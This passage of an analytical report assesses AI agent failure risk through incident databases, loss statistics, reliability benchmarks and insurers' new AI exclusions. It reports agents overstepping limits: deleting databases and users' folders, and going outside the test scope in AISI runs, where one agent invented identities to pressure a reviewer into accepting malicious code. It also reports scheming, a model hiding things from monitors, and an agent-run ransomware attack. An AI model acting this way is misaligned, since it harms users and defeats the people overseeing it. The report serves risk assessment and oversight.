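Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) report almost the same number of incidents, 698, in *Scheming in the wild*, a study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but the similarity is a coincidence. They looked for signs of scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what the user or developer wants, and also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. They collected about 3.4 million posts from X, dated between October 2025 and March 2026, that included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. One language model discarded most of the posts, and another scored the rest from 0 to 9. After the researchers merged duplicates, 698 incidents scored 5 or more, 516 of them exactly 5.

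They found that the harm was mostly limited, minor or easy to repair. This gives the optimists some support, but the study was designed to exclude ordinary mistakes. They instructed the scoring model to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors, which score below 5. So the count might omit a case where an agent carelessly deletes a database without seeming to defy anyone, even though such accidents matter a great deal for whether failures stay bounded.

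The 44 incidents mentioned after the Hugging Face intrusion come from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies reported two anonymously. METR grades each incident by how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it deceived people, but not by the damage. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, which suggests that Anthropic discloses more, not necessarily that its agents behave worse. METR says it can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

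The largest collection is the OECD's monitor, described in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models sort about 1,000 news events a day and keep those in which AI caused harm or plausibly could have. The monitor covers all kinds of AI, and its total includes hazards that harmed nobody. Its software writes each summary when the record is created, which may explain why its PocketOS entry is out of date.

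*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a catalogue specifically for agents, with 487 records that each include a source and a supporting quotation. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself, and in 81 of those somebody suffered real harm. Most of the others are security researchers' demonstrations or reports of flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

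| Collection | What it counts | Money lost | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: 695 | Failures between deployed agents and people, 2016–2026 | In accounts of single cases | In accounts of single cases |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues: 698 | Signs of scheming or related behaviour in posts on X | In accounts of single cases | In accounts of single cases |
| METR: 44 | Agents knowingly acting against users' intentions | Not graded | Not graded |
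| OECD: more than 17,000 | News events in which AI caused harm or could have | Sometimes in the summary | Sometimes in the summary |
| Kumar and colleagues: 487 | Agent failures, attacks, demonstrations and reported flaws | A field too rarely filled in to analyse | No figures published |

None of these collections can therefore give the total or average loss from agents' failures, or the usual time to repair them. A new reporting standard may only partly fix this. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 items for governments to collect, but economic loss is optional and no item covers recovery time.

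### Incidents that never reach a list

The number of unreported incidents is hard to estimate. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used software to find 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI over 18 months. It reports that the OECD's collection has over 17,000 incidents and the AI Incident Database has over 1,600 reports. But the Reddit posts include people's fears as well as things that happened to them, and many concern chatbots or jobs. In a check of 50 posts the software had selected, about 30% weren't about AI harm at all. The gap suggests that the databases miss a lot, but the ratio of database entries to Reddit posts can't be used as the share of incidents that get reported.

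Which incidents get reported also depends on who is looking. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 24% of their 336 main records, but leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raised the share to 40%. Not much can be inferred from either figure about how risky it is to use an agent.

The details are often wrong too. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source they could find for each. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model name. They could not confirm another seven, and the sources contradicted two, including the deleted Swedish television season.

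These gaps matter less for $100 million losses, which public companies have to explain, than for lost records at private firms.

### The rule of three

Even if the 695 incidents were a fair sample and none had cost $100 million, the true rate of very large losses could still be fairly high.

If each incident has a probability *p* of becoming a very large loss, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent incidents is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When none has occurred, the highest plausible *p* is usually taken to be the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

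With 695 incidents, the upper limit is 3/695, or 0.43%. With only the 242 high-autonomy cases, it is 1.2%. If agents caused 10,000 comparable incidents a year, a limit of 0.43% would mean up to 43 losses of at least $100 million. The true number could be zero, but 695 incidents without such a loss are too few to rule out a rate that most people would consider disastrous.

The limit applies to each recorded incident, not to each task. Agents may complete millions of tasks successfully for every failure that is recorded in a database, so the risk per task is presumably far smaller. Including unreported small failures would also lower the share of failures that turn out to be very large.

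### When a few losses dominate the total

The rule of three uses only whether a loss passed the threshold. A model of how loss sizes vary can give more information. The usual model for losses that are mostly small but occasionally enormous is the *Pareto tail*. Under this model, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest loss counted and α is the *tail index*. A lower index means a heavier tail, in which large losses are more common.

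If the minimum loss is $10,000 and the index is 1, losses become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. They become about 32 times rarer if the index is 1.5, and only five times rarer if it is 0.7. These differences become very large over the four tenfold increases from $10,000 to $100 million.

| Tail index | Average loss | Expected losses above $1 million in 695 | Expected losses above $100 million in 695 | Chance of none above $100 million |
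|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $30,000 | 0.7 | 0.0007 | 99.9% |
| 1 | Infinite | 7 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 0.7 | Infinite | 28 | 1.1 | 33% |

An infinite average means that the average of past losses never settles, even though each loss is finite. It keeps jumping as new record losses arrive, so the average so far is a poor guide to what the next few years will cost.

In practice, the average then depends mostly on the largest possible loss. With an index of 0.7, the average loss would be about $505,000 if every loss were capped at $100 million, and about $2.1 million if the cap were $10 billion. With an index of 1.5, it would be just under $30,000 under either cap. Whether an agent's losses are capped therefore matters more when the tail is heavier.

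A clean record is only weak evidence that the average is finite. Suppose someone is 80% confident that the index is 1.5, which implies a finite average, and otherwise thinks it is 1, which implies an infinite one. A clean record is 99.9% likely if the index is 1.5 and 93% likely if it is 1, so it should raise their confidence in 1.5 only to 81%. It would take about 30,000 incidents to bring the chance of a clean record under an index of 1 down to 5%. A clean record is stronger evidence against an index of 0.7, though an index of 0.7 would still produce one a third of the time.

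Medium-sized losses would be far more informative. If all 695 incidents had cost at least $10,000, an index of 1 would predict about seven losses above $1 million, and the chance of seeing at most one would be under 1%. Publicly known losses of that size are rare, and the one at Moonwell wasn't an agent's own action. How strongly this supports the optimists depends on how many of the 695 cost at least $10,000. If only 70 did, the same index would predict 0.7 losses above $1 million, and seeing at most one would be the most likely result. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth, because the repositories don't systematically record the amounts. Recording them would help settle the argument without waiting for a disaster.

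### Why real incidents don't fit the model

Many of the incidents in the study, such as a chatbot's declaration of love, cost no money, so a distribution that starts at $10,000 can't describe them.

The incidents aren't independent, since many agents share a model, a software tool or a badly designed permission. If the 695 incidents came from only 50 underlying causes, and incidents with the same cause tended to end the same way, the rule of three would give a limit of 6% per cause instead of 0.43% per incident.

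The distribution is also likely to change. If people give agents larger accounts than Lobstar Wilde's, the same mistakes will cost more, and a record that goes back to 2016 will be a poor guide to 2027. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found mostly minor harm, but they call that finding a snapshot of an early stage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, suggests that incidents are becoming rarer relative to use while the largest losses grow. It says agents' losses could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the worst risks.

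With caps on losses, by contrast, a Pareto tail fitted to small losses could badly overstate the danger. If every agent had an enforced loss limit of $1 million and failures were independent, one failure could not cause a $100 million loss, whatever the tail index was below the limit.

### Tails measured in other fields

Because we lack loss amounts for agent failures, the nearest evidence comes from other kinds of loss. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects several estimates of the tail index. Studies of cyber losses put it at 0.6 to 0.7. A study of banks' operational losses, which come from failed processes, people and systems, found indices between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two by a statistically significant margin. One insurer's marine losses had an index of about 0.9.

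*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reached a similar result for cyber events from 2008 to 2020. It used Hill's method, which estimates the index from how far the largest losses exceed a high threshold. The estimates were generally below 1 across business sectors, which implies an infinite average.

The operational losses may be a better comparison for agents than the cyber losses. Knight Capital's loss, for example, was operational and involved no attack. Cyber losses often involve criminals who look for valuable targets and try to do as much damage as possible, whereas an agent that makes a mistake isn't trying to maximize the damage. However, an agent with an employee's credentials can reach much of what an intruder with the same credentials could.

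These estimates could also make the tails look heavier than they are, since large losses will be overrepresented if companies disclose them more often than small ones. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses about 10,000 recorded cyber incidents to check which kinds of loss an agent might cause, but rightly does not use them to estimate how often agents would lead to insurance claims.

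Some people who build agents share critics' concern about rare, extreme failures. In *It's time to be right*, Brooker (2026) describes work on agents at AWS and argues that the industry pays too little attention to their worst results. He draws the range of outcomes as a Cauchy distribution, which has a tail index of 1, but this is an illustration, not a measurement.

Together, these figures make an index near or below 1 plausible for agents with broad access and no enforced caps, but they don't show that agents' losses already follow a distribution with such an index.

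### Do small accidents predict large ones?

If large losses are too rare to count, small ones might serve as a warning. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every workplace accident that causes a serious injury, 29 similar accidents cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. If the ratio is stable, a company can estimate its risk of a serious accident by counting harmless ones, and reduce that risk by preventing them.

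Critics of this idea say disasters often have different causes from minor injuries. Preventing slips and falls, for example, does little to stop a tank from overflowing. BP's refinery in Texas City had been reporting fewer ordinary injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

In a Pareto model, the share of losses above $1 million that also exceed $100 million depends heavily on the tail index. The share is one in 1,000 with an index of 1.5, one in 100 with an index of 1, and one in 25 with an index of 0.7. The number of very large losses can't be predicted from a count of smaller ones unless the index is known and stays the same.

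The two large automated losses from before AI agents differ in whether smaller accidents came first. Knight Capital had a smaller accident ten months earlier but failed to use it as a warning. CrowdStrike had no smaller accidents to count, because its earlier mismatched files hadn't crashed anything.

For agents, the best evidence that small accidents matter comes from Wang, Alam and colleagues, who rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline. In the Replit case, for instance, they gave an agent a bug to fix in a project whose tests used the live database, and built a matching version whose tests used a temporary one. Across all 96 incidents, agents running on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard.

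Of the 72 recorded incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those cases, the agent did what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard. An agent that doesn't notice that its tests will wipe a live database makes the same mistake whether the database holds a hobby project or a hospital's records. Small accidents are therefore a good warning of large ones with the same cause, but a much weaker warning of losses that need something extra, such as a fault that reaches thousands of companies at once.

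Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their count to near-miss reporting in aviation, where pilots and controllers report dangerous situations that ended safely. Their monthly total rose from 65 incidents to 319 over the five months, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only by a factor of 1.7. They offer several possible explanations, including more capable models, wider use and more people posting evidence. If the rise came mostly from wider use, and the mix of small and large failures stayed the same, very large losses would also become about five times as frequent.

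Aviation is a useful model, but its near-miss reports don't measure risk. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA warns against using reports from its voluntary system to estimate how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common. Such reports are good for finding hazards. A company that reads about Replit can check whether its own tests touch live data, and separate them if they do, without knowing how often that mistake leads to disaster.

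## Reliability tests: whether severe errors become rarer as models improve

Researchers can use tests to measure how often agents fail severely and compare the rates between models, because they know how many times each agent ran. They can't calculate these rates from lists of incidents, because nobody counts the tasks that go well. Most of the rates that researchers and developers published in 2026 improved with newer models, although they got worse with one major release. But agents are also taking more actions in each run, which could cancel out the improvement.

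### Measuring reliability separately from success

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks might fail on the same fifth every time, or on a different fifth each time. The first kind is easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which tasks to do by hand. Both kinds can have the same success rate, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability separately, on four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Narayanan is a co-author, so this evidence comes partly from the leading optimists.

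| Dimension | Question | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | They ran each task five times and compared the results, the steps and the cost |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | They reworded instructions, changed data formats and injected faults such as timeouts into about a fifth of tool calls |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | They asked the agent after each task how sure it was |
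| Safety | How bad are its failures? | A language model read the record of each run and graded any broken rules by severity |

The score for consistency of results is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task in which the agent succeeds. Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is consistent.

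The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

The reliability tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds in a database. The tests included only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

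### Reliability rose less than success

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress brought only small improvements in reliability. Their university, Princeton, publishes results for each model. In *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the March 2024 model completed 20.5% of the airline tasks and scored 0.70 for reliability. In *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the April 2026 model completed 79.5% and scored 0.89.

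That comparison makes the gap look larger than it is, because a weak agent can earn a fairly high reliability score by failing consistently. A fairer comparison is how much each score's shortfall from perfect has shrunk. On the airline tasks, the shortfall in success shrank by 74% and the shortfall in reliability by 63%, so by this measure reliability improved nearly as much as success.

On GAIA, reliability improved less than success. The weakest agent in the GAIA table in Princeton's *Benchmark* answers 12.9% of the questions correctly and scores 0.69 for reliability. GPT-5.5 answers 62.8% correctly and scores 0.79, according to its page in Princeton's *Agent*. Its gap to a perfect success rate is 57% smaller than the weakest agent's, but its gap to perfect reliability is only 32% smaller. Another agent answers only 25.7% correctly but scores 0.82 for reliability, higher than GPT-5.5. Reliability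 therefore seems to lag most on open-ended tasks, which are closer to the work people now give agents.

An agent that could tell when it was about to fail could stop and ask for help before doing damage. Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at identifying which tasks they will get wrong. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 was more confident about a randomly chosen success than a randomly chosen failure 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

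In February 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* announced the first version of the study, which covered 14 models. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers corrected the consistency formula for the final version, because it had given zero to every task with mixed results, and closed loopholes that let agents look up GAIA's answers. They also added four newer models. All four were noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

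### Fewer violations, but not much milder ones

The safety results are the most direct evidence on severe errors. The grading model checked whether agents on the airline tasks had broken rules, for example by cancelling a booking without permission, refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Each run with a violation got a severity of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high), based on its worst violation. Princeton reports severity as an inverted harm score, in which higher is better.

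| Model | Released | Runs with a violation | Average severity of those runs | Rate × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 64.1% | 0.70 | 0.449 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.1% | 0.625 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 6.4% | 0.60 | 0.038 |

Between the oldest and newest of these models, violations became ten times rarer, but their average severity fell by only a seventh. Nearly all of the twelvefold drop in the last column comes from agents breaking rules less often. An older table, Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, has a similar pattern across 13 models. The agent with the most severe violations in that table followed the rules 97% of the time.

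Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. That can be true of GPT-5.5, but given its average severity of 0.60, 20% of its violations must have been high if the rest were all medium, or 47% if the rest were all low.

These severity figures are rough. Twenty-six tasks run five times each make 130 runs, so GPT-5.5's average is probably based on fewer than ten violations, and one more or less would change it noticeably. The difference in severity between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is too small to be meaningful. The grader, GPT-4o, is also a language model and makes mistakes. The tenfold drop in frequency is much too large to be explained by the small sample or grading errors, and it supports the optimists' view. But there's little sign here that agents' remaining mistakes are becoming harmless. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge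 or refund, which matters for an agent with spending authority.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The airline database is imaginary, so no real customer could lose anything. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a test that was not isolated from the outside world. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the most the models could do.

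In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI counted actions that went beyond the scope of the test and targeted real people or organisations on the live internet. Going online alone didn't count, because AISI had allowed it.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing changes, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance kept the attempt from succeeding. Such vigilance can prevent harm, but it doesn't limit the damage if it fails.

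| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% rate is less alarming than it looks because the nine runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't succeed without going out of bounds. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had likewise faced exercises that were probably impossible. In other AISI runs, though, the agent went out of bounds even when it had the instructions it needed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

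The test is therefore better evidence that agents can do this than of how often they do. It also adds to the evidence on detection. AISI stopped everything within about an hour of noticing, but the behaviour started on 25 July and the alert didn't come until the 28th. It came from general security monitoring, because there was no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions.

### Destructive actions across OpenAI's models

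When developers release a major model, they publish a system card, which reports on the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four successive models on how well they avoid accidental destruction, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
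| Preserving the user's work while undoing its own | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

In the second, harder test, the agent has to undo its own changes after a long run without touching those that a simulated user made in the meantime. OpenAI trained its models specifically for this, and the scores improved a lot. But GPT-5.5 scored only 0.57, which suggests that it still failed to protect the user's work in more than 40% of these difficult cases.

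A second kind of test better reflects ordinary use. OpenAI had a new model continue recorded coding sessions by its own staff from some point in each, and simulated the responses of outside systems so that nothing real could break. The simulation was realistic enough that another model, asked to pick out the genuine session, was right only 52.5% of the time. A monitoring program then graded each continuation from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data.

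GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on several minor kinds of misbehaviour, such as acting when the user had only asked a question.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, though the rates remained low. Some users lost files. OpenAI explained that when the model had full access to a computer, it sometimes tried to set up a temporary folder and mistakenly deleted the user's home folder instead.

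In *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, the data company Toloka found that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on a set of 711 business tasks in every matching configuration, even though it beat the older model on most public tests. GPT-5.6 usually found the right information but then kept acting, for example by creating duplicate records. Toloka sells AI evaluations, and outsiders can't easily check its result because the tasks are private. But the result agrees with what OpenAI found about its own model.

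GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also found it significantly less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. But Sol was worse than GPT-5.5, so halving its rate doesn't necessarily make Astra better than GPT-5.5. Astra is also better at hiding things from monitors when researchers tell it to, so a small part of the drop could reflect misbehaviour the monitors missed. *GPT-6 Astra*, an independent commentary on LessWrong, says Sol was much worse than Anthropic's models on destructive actions. It also objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from flags on everyday tasks.

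Over the nearly nine months from GPT-5.2 to Astra, OpenAI's models probably became less destructive on comparable tasks, but the improvement was uneven and at most a few-fold. A company that updated its agent with each new release would have switched to a more destructive model partway through that period.

### Fewer errors per action, more actions per run

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If an agent takes *n* actions in a run and makes a severe error with probability *p* at each action, it makes *p* × *n* severe errors per run on average. If *p* falls tenfold while *n* rises a hundredfold, that average rises tenfold.

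If OpenAI's figure of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, applied to every action, an agent that took 50 actions in a typical run would have about a 0.5% chance of making at least one severe error. If a better model made a severe error only once in 100,000 actions, but people trusted it with jobs of 5,000 actions, the chance per job would rise to 4.9%.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors per action | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
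| Actions per run | 50 | 5,000 |
| Expected severe errors per run | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Expected severe errors per 5,000 actions | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The last row supports the optimists' best reply. If the longer run does as much useful work as a hundred short ones, the newer model makes a tenth as many severe errors for the same work and is the better choice of the two. But if people then give agents a hundred times as much to do, the total number of severe errors still goes up, and an insurer has to pay for all of them.

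Longer runs can also mean that people check the work less often. A person who reviews the result of every 50-action run checks the work 100 times in 5,000 actions. If the agent takes all 5,000 actions in one run, the person might check only once, at the end. By then, a mistake at action 200 could have affected everything after it, and it could be too late to undo.

It is fairly obvious that *n* is rising, but not how fast, because developers don't publish the average number of actions per run. Agents ran for 11 days on the Bun and Fermat projects. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* announced a mode in which one agent hands parts of a job to others, and OpenAI added always-on agents in late September, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If Astra makes half as many severe errors per action as Sol, any user who has it take more than twice as many actions per run as Sol did should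 expect a higher number of severe errors per run.

The formula has limits. A longer run gives an agent more chances to notice and repair its mistakes, so fewer of them would matter. Errors also cluster, as AISI's 19 actions in 10 runs did, so fewer runs may go wrong than if errors were independent, but those that do may go wrong more badly. The expected loss also depends on the average damage per error, which grows when people give agents wider permissions.

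### What a laboratory leaves out

An agent on τ-bench can use only the tools the test provides, so the worst it can do is mishandle an imaginary booking. At PocketOS, the agent found a powerful token in a file unrelated to its job. A test without such a token can't show what an agent would do with one. Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have identified the weakness behind Replit's deletion before release. That is plausible, but they made the argument after the deletion, when they knew which weakness to look for.

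Tests also can't show whether anyone can undo the damage. A grader reading a record of an agent deleting a database would probably give the error the highest severity, whether or not the hosting company had kept a backup, as PocketOS's hosting company had.

Adding up the error rates of agents tested separately would miss harm that arises when agents act together. Rabanser and colleagues tested each agent alone, and OpenAI's simulation continues one coding session at a time. In AISI's runs, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents used what it had left.

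Rare disasters are hard to find even in a perfect simulation. If none occurred in 130 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and confirming that by observation alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. Aircraft makers instead analyse how each part can fail and add independent backups. This is much harder for a language model because nobody can list all the ways it might fail. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than they would in use. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

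## Insurers' new exclusions, wordings and prices

Insurers have to put a price on an agent's errors, which reliability tests only count. They lose money if the price is too low and lose customers if it is too high. In 2026 many American insurers gained permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, while some cyber insurers promised to cover it. Although the exclusions look like the fourth warning sign, insurers repricing or refusing the risk, insurers began filing them before the accidents at PocketOS and Hugging Face. There also seems to be no public record of an insurer paying a claim for an agent's own mistake.

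### How an insurer prices a risk

Insurers base a premium mainly on the expected number of claims multiplied by their expected size. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that run agents. Each firm has a 1% chance of a claim each year, and the average claim is $200,000. The insurer expects ten claims costing $2 million in total, or $2,000 per firm. It adds, say, $700 per firm for staff and brokers. It also needs capital in case a bad year costs $5 million. If investors supply the extra $3 million and want a 10% return, that adds $300 per firm, which brings the premium to $3,000.

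If the insurer has no claims history, it might still think 1% is the most likely rate but see a one-in-four chance that the true rate is 5%. The expected rate is then 2%, and expected claims double to $4,000 per firm. At the 5% rate, claims would total $10 million, so the insurer must hold $6 million in capital beyond the claims it expects to pay, and the return on that capital adds $600 per firm. With the same $700 for expenses, the premium is $5,300, which is 77% higher than with a claims history, although no agent has done any harm. A price rise therefore meets the fourth warning sign only if insurers give paid claims as the reason.

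An insurer facing a new risk can charge more, exclude the risk, or cover it expressly, often with a separate price and cap. It can also limit what it pays, usually through a *sublimit*, a lower maximum for one kind of loss within the policy's overall limit. Many insurers had done none of these things for AI. Their policies gave *silent cover*, neither expressly including nor excluding AI losses, so the insurer might have to pay for losses it had never priced. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes insurers now deciding how much of this risk to keep, price separately or exclude.

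### The standard exclusions of January 2026

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published forms, effective January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. This insurance pays when a business injures somebody, damages their property or harms them through what it publishes, for example by defaming them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports Verisk's description of the three main forms.

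| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes if generative AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three exclusions are optional, so an insurer can add one to a risky customer's policy and leave it off other policies. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big “I”, an association of American insurance agents, reproduces their shared definition, which covers any trained system that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. This includes agents built on language models, but also chatbots that only draft advertisements.

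The link to AI can also be slight. According to Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a claim arising from a builder's cost estimate could fall within the broadest form even if the builder used AI only for that estimate.

However, these forms would change little for most agent accidents known so far. PocketOS itself bore most of the loss from its deleted database, and liability insurance doesn't pay for a policyholder's own losses. Its customers' lost bookings probably wouldn't have counted as property damage, because the standard American policy doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property. CG 40 47 would matter much more if an agent injured someone, for example by starting a machine that crushed their hand.

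Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the exclusions. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filings or similar records by the end of July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. These are state-level records, so one insurer working in 40 states can account for 40 or more. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but says not all of the groups have used them.

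Even a form in force may never be added to a customer's policy. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains that insurers often get a form approved early and decide later which customers to apply it to. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Artzt and deVadoss claim more than the evidence supports when they write, in *Agentic AI and the law*, that most large insurers have adopted the ISO wording or something broader.

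### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion for three other kinds of policy, which cover managers sued by investors, professionals who make costly errors, and people who mishandle money they look after for others, such as a pension fund. It excludes claims arising from anyone's use of AI, not only the customer's. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions and, read literally, might include a spam filter.

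It is unclear whether courts would read it so literally. The law firm Jones Day notes that courts traditionally interpret exclusions narrowly and in the customer's favour. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that the scope of the new AI exclusions will stay uncertain until courts test them.

AIG and Great American also asked regulators to approve AI exclusions. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Its filing is therefore evidence that it wanted the option to use exclusions, but not that it had withdrawn cover from anyone.

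### Cyber insurers chose to cover AI

Cyber insurance pays for things like restoring systems after an attack and replacing income lost while they are down. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* describes it as the most stable source of cover for AI losses so far. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that leading cyber insurers have added *affirmative cover*, or wording that expressly includes AI. This wording may confirm, for instance, that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure, or that a payment made on deepfaked instructions counts as fraud.

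A policy may pay much less for an AI claim than its headline limit. In Infosecurity Magazine's example, a company with $5 million of cyber cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. If an agent's mistake caused a $3 million loss, the company would bear $2.5 million of it.

Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, from August 2026, draws on eight industry executives as well as analysts. It reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wordings and that insurers were mostly clarifying existing cover, not removing it. QBE said it would still cover a conventional cyber incident that began with AI. But some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions, including one for an agent that works as designed and makes an expensive decision, which they might not class as a cyber event. A likely example is an agent that has permission to order stock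 and buys ten years' supply of tyres.

A few insurers sell separate policies for AI errors. Munich Re offers up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is half the $100 million threshold for a major loss, and large American companies carry an average of $120 million in cyber cover, according to Swiss Re figures in Digital Insurance's *Cyber insurance rising AI risk opens a growth opportunity*. But low limits are normal for a new product, because insurers want to learn from small claims before they risk large ones.

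### When the agent's credentials are valid

Most cyber policies are written for losses from a security event, such as a stranger breaking in or an employee stealing data, but an AI agent can destroy data without one. Infosecurity Magazine cites PocketOS, where an agent sent a valid token and no attacker was involved.

PocketOS's insurer, if it had one, might not have been able to refuse to pay. Nobody had given the agent that token for the job, so a lawyer could argue that its access was unauthorised even though the token was valid. The argument would be weaker for Amazon's Kiro, because engineers had knowingly let it use their permissions. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, and that cover would fit both cases better than cover for a break-in.

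In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig reported what it believes was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from beginning to end. Artzt and deVadoss recount how the agent broke into a company, encrypted its live database and then destroyed it. The agent discarded the encryption key, so paying a ransom couldn't have recovered the data. A company hit by that attack has a fairly ordinary cyber claim, but it might have had none if its own agent had destroyed the same database with a valid password.

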